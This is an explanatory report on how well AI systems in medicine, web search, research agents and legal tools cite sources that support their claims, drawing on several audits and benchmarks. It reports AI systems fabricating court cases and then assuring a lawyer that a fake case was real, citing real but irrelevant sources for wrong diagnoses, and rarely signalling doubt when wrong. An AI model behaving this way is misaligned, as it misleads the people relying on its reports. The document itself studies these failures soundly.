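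Ten rare-disease specialists separately reviewed DeepRare's references in 180 cases and rated them 95.4% accurate on average. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement with the system's reasoning chains. According to the rare-disease organisation Global Genes, the specialists were judging whether the cited evidence was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's conclusions, which it can be even when a conclusion is wrong.

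Suppose a patient has weak thighs, a dry mouth and reduced reflexes, and a system wrongly diagnoses myasthenia gravis. It could accurately cite one paper showing that myasthenia gravis causes muscle weakness and another on how to treat it. But reflexes are normal in myasthenia gravis, while reduced reflexes and a dry mouth are typical of Lambert-Eaton syndrome. The system matched the wrong disease to the patient, and a reader couldn't find that mistake by checking the papers, because neither mentions this patient.

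The two percentages for DeepRare suggest that this may be common. If the 180 reviewed cases resembled the symptom-based tests, about 43% of the first-ranked diagnoses were wrong. If each case also had the same number of references, 89% of the references for wrong diagnoses would have been accurate even if every inaccurate reference belonged to one of those diagnoses. The true figure depends on how often DeepRare was right in the reviewed cases.

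Zhao, Wu and colleagues report two kinds of citation failure. In one, the system produced a plausible web address that did not exist. In the other, it gave the wrong diagnosis and then cited sources irrelevant to the patient. Software can catch most failures of the first kind by testing the link, but someone has to question the diagnosis to catch the second kind.

Ahmed and colleagues add that DeepRare may find different evidence each time it runs, so an auditor can't always reproduce its references. A stored graph such as theirs avoids this, but it keeps returning old evidence until someone updates it.

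### Good citations and missing evidence

An answer can cite well and still leave out most of what matters. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MedProbeBench*, measure the two separately. They ask AI systems to write expert reference entries on 50 types of tumour, and compare the results with the World Health Organization's own entries. Software splits the originals into 5,133 single claims. The evidence scores include:

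- **Coverage:** the share of the original claims that also appear in the system's entry.
- **Search:** 0.6 × the share of the original references that the system found + 0.4 × a score for citing enough references.
- **Consistency:** whether the cited pages support the claims, counting only claims with a usable link.

If the original entry has 100 claims and a system reproduces ten of them, cites five, and finds support for all five, its consistency is perfect even though its coverage is only 10%. A system that cites as many references as the original, but none of the same ones, still gets a search score of 0.4. The best of the 17 systems that Liu and colleagues tested scored 0.631 out of 1 overall, which also includes ratings of general quality.

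The World Health Organization's entries cite a source for only 43% of their claims, so HEG-TKG's 37% is not unusual by the standards of expert writing. But readers of a model's answer have less to go on when a claim has no citation, because the answer, unlike an official classification, was not written by experts they can rely on.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the relevant evidence for a patient without a clear question to guide them. It has 1,536 test items, written in Chinese. "Evidence-traceable" refers to the marking scheme, which links each medical criterion to a passage in a published source. The ten models tested included two built for medicine, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence.

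All ten models scored almost perfectly, between 0.975 and 0.997, on multiple-choice questions about guidelines. Scores fell to between 0.292 and 0.658 on written cases that stated the problem and supplied the necessary facts. They were lowest, between 0.182 and 0.447, when the model was given a real laboratory report without being told what was wrong. The formats and marking schemes differ, so the drop does not reflect difficulty alone, but knowing a guideline was clearly not enough to use it well.

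The laboratory items had separate scores for each stage of the reasoning. The table applies the stages to a version of the kidney question in which the doctor supplies only blood results:

| Stage | In the kidney case | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant information | Notice the signs of poor kidney function | 0.770 |
| Calculate | Work out the filtration rate of 38 | 0.392 |
| Match evidence | State the dosing rule for that rate and name its source | 0.165 |
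| Apply evidence | Use the rule for this patient | 0.366 |
| Recommend | Give the right dose and follow-up | 0.160 |
| Avoid listed critical errors | Do not recommend a dangerous dose | 0.955 |

Every model scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it. One likely reason is that matching required the model to name a source, so a model could apply the right rule and still lose those points. The doctor then gets sound reasoning but no reference to check. The high score in the last row means only that the answers rarely contained an error on the list, and a vague answer can also avoid those errors.

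Part of the shortfall may be due to short answers, since two of the models scored higher when Zhao, Yang and colleagues asked them for more detail. The marks for applying evidence are also uncertain, because the doctors who checked these automatic marks agreed only moderately with one another.

### What a clinician still has to check

Doctors don't have time to check every claim in an answer, so they have to choose which ones to check. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a typical answer contains 28 clinical claims and that verifying them by hand takes about 70 minutes. They expect HEG-TKG to cut this by 50% to 64%, but the remaining 25 to 35 minutes would still be longer than the 15-minute consultation they have in mind.

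Judging a source by its reputation is quick but not sufficient. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, family doctors described checking the reliability and methods of a model's sources, which gave them a sense of security. But most of the misplaced identifiers in the neuromuscular study led to real papers in PubMed, and a good journal can publish a trial that is irrelevant to the patient.

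It makes more sense to start with the recommendation and work back to the few claims it depends on. The doctor can open the sources for those claims and compare the patients described there with the patient being treated. If the recommendation combines several facts, the doctor also has to judge whether it follows from them. For a diagnosis, it is useful to ask which of the patient's symptoms the suggested disease would not explain. The answer's references are unlikely to show this, because the system selected them to fit its suggestion.

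The doctor also needs to search outside the cited sources for evidence the answer omits, such as a later trial or a warning about a drug the patient already takes. In the kidney case, a doctor with two minutes could skip step 1, find the limit of 30 in Source 2's description of its patients, and look up the dosing advice for a rate of 38.

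## Audits of web search, research agents and legal tools

Outside medicine, citations point to more varied material. An AI search engine links to whatever web pages it found, a research agent may cite its own calculations, and a legal tool cites court decisions that a later court may have overturned. Auditors of these systems have measured different things, so their figures can seem to contradict one another.

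### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

About one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support in the cited pages, according to a November news report, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026). AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above ordinary search results. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

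Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software collected trending searches in 19 subject areas and entered them into Google from a location in the United States. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews, which typically cited eight pages each. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages that its overview cited. This gave 98,020 verdicts:

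| Verdict | Meaning | Share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
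| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows contain 10,816 claims, or 11.0% of the total. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so the share of overviews with a problem is much higher than 11.0%. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim.

Like SourceCheckup in medicine, this test passes a claim if any page cited in the overview supports it. The 11% is therefore not the share of misleading markers, and a reader who opens only the link beside a claim could find support less often than the figure suggests.

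The figure may also be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not read social media and video sites, which account for 14% of the links. If those sites supported every omitted or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some other pages had changed by the time the software read them. In the climate category, which is largely weather searches, the cited pages supported only 48% of claims, mostly because the forecasts had since changed.

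Human reviewers confirmed the model's verdicts in 98 of 100 cases, including all 60 that recorded a failure. But they reviewed only 20 of the "clear" verdicts and found one too generous. If the model missed an unsupported claim in 5% of all the cases it judged "clear", the overall rate would rise from 11% to about 15%.

The sample consisted of trending searches, so more than a third of the overviews were about sport and only 74 were about health. It fairly represents what many people were searching for that spring, but is less informative about long, specific questions whose answers someone might use to make a decision.

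### Why other audits found less support

Two other audits of AI Overviews found much less support. Oumi, a company that builds AI models for checking claims, tested the overviews at the request of *The New York Times*. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested them on health questions in September 2026.

| Audit | Questions | What the checker compared with each claim | Claims with support |
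|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | All the pages that the overview cited | 89.0% |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions with known answers | The passages that Google's links highlighted | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 56.7% (estimate) |

The checkers in each audit saw a different amount of text. If a page supports a claim in its last paragraph but Google's link highlights the first paragraph, the claim would pass the audit in the first row and fail the one in the second. Which audit's test to use depends on what a citation should do for the reader. A link to the wrong paragraph still lets a reader check the claim, though it takes longer.

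The audits also used different checkers. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an openly available classifier from Oumi. Of the statements it could classify, it labelled 47.1% as supported. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders labelled 67 as supported and HallOumi labelled 54, so Agnoli and colleagues raised the overall figure to 56.7%. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 69%.

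Harder questions probably explain some of the gap between the two studies, but perhaps not most of it. Among the trending searches, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. On Agnoli and colleagues' questions, HallOumi found support for 52.2% of statements when the question was simple and 46.3% when it was complex. That six-point difference is small compared with the gap between the studies, although even the simple questions were probably harder than a typical trending search.

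In one unsupported statement, an overview advised a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. Another 20.8% of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no citation. Overviews that cited nothing were more common on high-risk questions, where mistakes could do more harm, than on low-risk ones (17.6% compared with 6.4%).

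Citations did not indicate which health overviews were medically sound. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews with sources earned 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 40.4% for those without. Among overviews with sources, the share of statements that the sources supported was unrelated to the grade.

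Agnoli and colleagues suggest that post-rationalization may be the reason, but also that the pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without the pages.

Accuracy can also rise over time while support from the sources falls. Oumi ran its test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the *New York Times* article, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of those correct answers that the sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

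An overview counts as correct if it answers the question correctly, but full support requires a source for every additional fact it states. A longer overview therefore has more chances to fall short of full support. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. The second objection has some merit, since few people search for such obscure facts, but it doesn't explain why support fell between two runs of the same test.

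Several links can add little, as one of the wrong answers shows. An overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the overview's three sources, a Facebook page gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both years. A reader who opened all three would have found some support for the wrong year and needed a fourth source, such as a Jamaican newspaper report from the day after the opening, to settle the date.

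### Naming the right article

The best-known earlier test of AI search used a different task, which was to identify the article an excerpt came from. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave the excerpts to eight search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

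The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT identified the wrong article 134 times but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies.

In that test, the tool had to find the source of a known text, whereas an auditor checking support is given a statement and its source and judges whether they agree. A tool that does well at one task may fail at the other. Some tools linked to a copy of an article on Yahoo News instead of the publisher's own page. An exact copy would pass a test of support because it supports the same statements as the original, but the publisher loses the credit and the visit. A tool could also name the right article and then misreport its contents in a summary.

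The Tow Center's 60% and Xu and colleagues' 11% cannot be used to measure how much AI search improved in a year, because the studies tested different products on different tasks. Some of the products had no permission to read the publishers' sites. The Tow Center also ran each query only once, although these tools can answer the same query differently on another attempt, and all the versions it tested are now old.

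For the EBU's later study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 complete answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, the German broadcaster and one of 22 participating organisations, reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. A correct answer with a poor source can cause trouble in news reporting because readers may need to know who made a claim before they can judge it.

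### How Kosmos cites code and papers

Research agents add a kind of source that search engines lack, since they can cite analyses that they carried out themselves. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe such an agent from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and the system then works for up to 12 hours:

1. It launches up to ten tasks at a time, some of which search the literature while others write and run code on the data.
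2. It adds summaries of the results to a shared store, which Mitchener and colleagues call a world model.
3. It uses that store to choose the next tasks, and repeats the cycle.
4. It writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook (a file that holds code together with its output).

An average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Nobody could read all of that afterwards, so the citations are the only practical way to check the work. A reader who doubts a number can open the notebook and run the code again.

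To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and had scientists in the relevant fields judge each one. The scientists tried to reproduce the statement with their own analysis or to find support for it in the literature. The counts below follow from the published percentages and the total:

| Type of statement | Rated accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
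| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations made up less than a fifth of the statements but more than a third of the errors (8 of 21). With only 19 interpretations in the sample, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. A gap this wide would still be unlikely if all three types of statement were equally reliable, although errors within one report may be related.

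The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited, so the percentages measure whether the statements were accurate, not whether the citations supported them. A statement could be accurate but cite the wrong notebook, or be wrong even though the cited notebook contained the number it reported.

### Markers on a research agent's conclusions

Every statement in a Kosmos report has a citation, so the presence of a citation could not have helped a reader tell the reliable types of statement from the unreliable one. Knowing the type of statement would have helped more. On GenProve's benchmark, models similarly traced inferences to sources less well than they traced quotations.

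A Kosmos run on brain chemistry shows that a marker on an inference step can leave out information. The data came from mice whose brains had cooled into a protective, hibernation-like state. Kosmos calculated that certain building blocks of DNA and RNA had become scarcer while the products made from them had become more plentiful, and concluded that the brain was recycling these building blocks instead of making new ones. Its numbers for the 15 most affected substances almost exactly matched those of the scientists who collected the data.

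However, the dataset recorded only the amount of each substance at one moment. Showing that the brain was not making new building blocks would require measuring reaction rates over time. Mitchener and colleagues accept that this part of the conclusion is not definitive. The notebook supports the evidence steps, which state the amounts. A marker from the conclusion to the same notebook would correctly show where the idea came from, but the notebook can't contain the missing measurement. Step 4 of the kidney answer has the same problem.

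Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score for interpretations to the system's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. They also note that independent evaluators found many of its claims too strong. A reader can't see either fault in a list of sources, because the code may be correct and the result significant even when the sentence interpreting the result claims too much.

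Tracing a statement back can also lead to a document that has no authority of its own. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) examined statements by several research agents and, in one case, traced two findings attributed to an earlier paper to a summary that the agent had stored internally. The record included neither the paper nor its abstract, so a reader could tell where the wording came from but not whether the paper contained those findings.

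Another agent claimed that earlier researchers had not tested a particular idea separately. The record held abstracts of four related papers, and none mentioned such a test. Abstracts leave out most of what researchers did, so the lack of a mention could not establish the claim. Both human and automatic reviewers judged it unverifiable. Researchers often claim that nobody has done something to show that their result is new, and such claims are especially hard to support with a citation marker.

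### An independent test in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) gave Kosmos three problems in radiation biology and then redid its analyses. For each hypothesis, they tested whether randomly chosen genes would do as well.

Kosmos's first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps prevent cancer. Across four cell types, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction to the one predicted. About 76% of random sets of five genes showed a relationship at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the hypothesis as false, but "unsupported" may be a better word, because with only four cell types, even a perfect ranking in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

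A second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes would predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One gene did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 types of cell, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat regard this as a well-supported discovery. The result is less striking if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the same data, since 39 in every 10,000 random genes would match it. Testing CDO1 on a new dataset would be better.

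The last hypothesis was that 12 genes together could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. A score based on these genes ranked patients better than about 98% of random 12-gene sets did, but 37% of random sets showed at least as large a difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat judged this result uncertain.

Three results, one good, one doubtful and one bad, are too few to estimate an error rate. The test is more useful as an example of checking a conclusion. A reader can use a notebook to confirm that Kosmos calculated a correlation correctly, but can't learn from it that most random sets of genes would have produced a correlation as strong unless someone thinks to add that comparison. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore had to run their own analysis to find the evidence against the first hypothesis.

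### Real cases that do not support the answer

Lawyers face a similar problem, because a court decision can be real and relevant and still not settle the question. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, studied this by putting just over 200 questions to three commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve documents from the companies' own legal databases. The products have changed since, so the results are out of date, but the team's classification of answers is still useful.

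"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" rated each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. It also rated the answer's main statements as grounded if a citation supported them, ungrounded if they had no citation, and misgrounded if they cited a real authority that did not support them. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

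Retrieval helped, but it did not bring the rate close to zero. The percentages combine false statements with misgrounded ones, so they do not give the rate of bad citations. Some of the test questions also contained a false premise, such as asking why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, when she had joined the majority. If lawyers ask such questions less often than the team did, the percentages overstate the risk in routine work.

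Checking that a case exists is not enough, because it may have been overruled. When the team asked about the constitutional standard for abortion regulations, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

*Casey* passes a check for existence because an overruled decision stays in the law reports and in legal databases. It may also pass a check for support, since a program that reads only the relevant passage will find that the court adopted the undue burden test. The program cannot tell from the 1992 opinion that the court overruled it thirty years later.

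The wording of a step affects what a reader has to check. "The court in *Casey* applied the undue burden test" is an evidence step, and it remains true. "The undue burden test applies today" is a conclusion that also requires that no later court has changed the law. Lawyers check that premise with a citator, a service that lists later decisions affecting a case. A legal AI tool could run the same check and show the result beside each marker, but the lawyer would still have to read the later decision to see which part of the earlier one it affected.

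An inapplicable case passes in much the same way. Suppose a tool answers a question about tenants in California by citing a Texas decision on a similar dispute. The decision exists and contains the rule, but it interprets a Texas statute and does not bind California courts. The matching words might also come from a dissenting judge, or from the court's account of an argument it rejected. A program that compares one sentence with one passage can easily miss these problems.

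In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a comparison of three specialist legal research products, ChatGPT and lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On a separate measure of whether answers cited relevant and valid authorities, the specialist products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%.

The AI tools did better than the lawyers overall, but their scores for authorities were low enough that a considerable share of answers could still have cited a weak or invalid one. The published results did not include the products the Stanford team tested, and the scoring was different, so we can't tell from the two evaluations how much those products have improved.

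### Incidents in courts and consultancies

The best-known legal incident involved references that a model produced from memory. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline in New York over an injury from a metal serving cart. In 2023, his lawyers filed a brief citing several earlier decisions that supported his case, but neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find them. Steven Schwartz, one of the man's lawyers, had used ChatGPT for the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without checking the cases.

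Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. When Judge Kevin Castel demanded copies, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also generated. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

ChatGPT had no legal database to search when Schwartz used it, so it generated the case names and opinions from its parameters. Searching for each case in an ordinary legal database would have shown within minutes that they were fabricated. Asking ChatGPT again could not reliably reveal this, because it had no source to check its first answer against.

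It is less clear where the false references came from in a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The government paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. After it appeared in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to refund part of its fee.

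The references appear to have come from the model's memory, since no search can return a work that nobody wrote. But Deloitte has not published a record of how the model produced them, and a model can also garble the details of a document it did retrieve. The client had relied on the firm to check its own sources. Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026) that a publication by KPMG, another large consultancy, was full of AI hallucinations.

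A company can be liable for false answers its AI system writes even when the system draws on real web pages. A German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews, which draw on pages that Google's search engine has found (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

Reports like these show that bad citations cause harm, but not how often. To calculate a rate, someone would need to know how many briefs and consultancy reports contained AI-generated references, and how many errors nobody noticed. A hundred incidents in a year would be much more alarming if lawyers had filed a thousand such briefs than if they had filed a million.

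The known incidents are also not typical. An opposing lawyer can discover an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case, and perhaps several later ones, to discover that it does not support the argument. If lawyers made both mistakes equally often, and opponents caught 90% of the invented cases but only 10% of the misused ones, invented cases would appear to be nine times as common.
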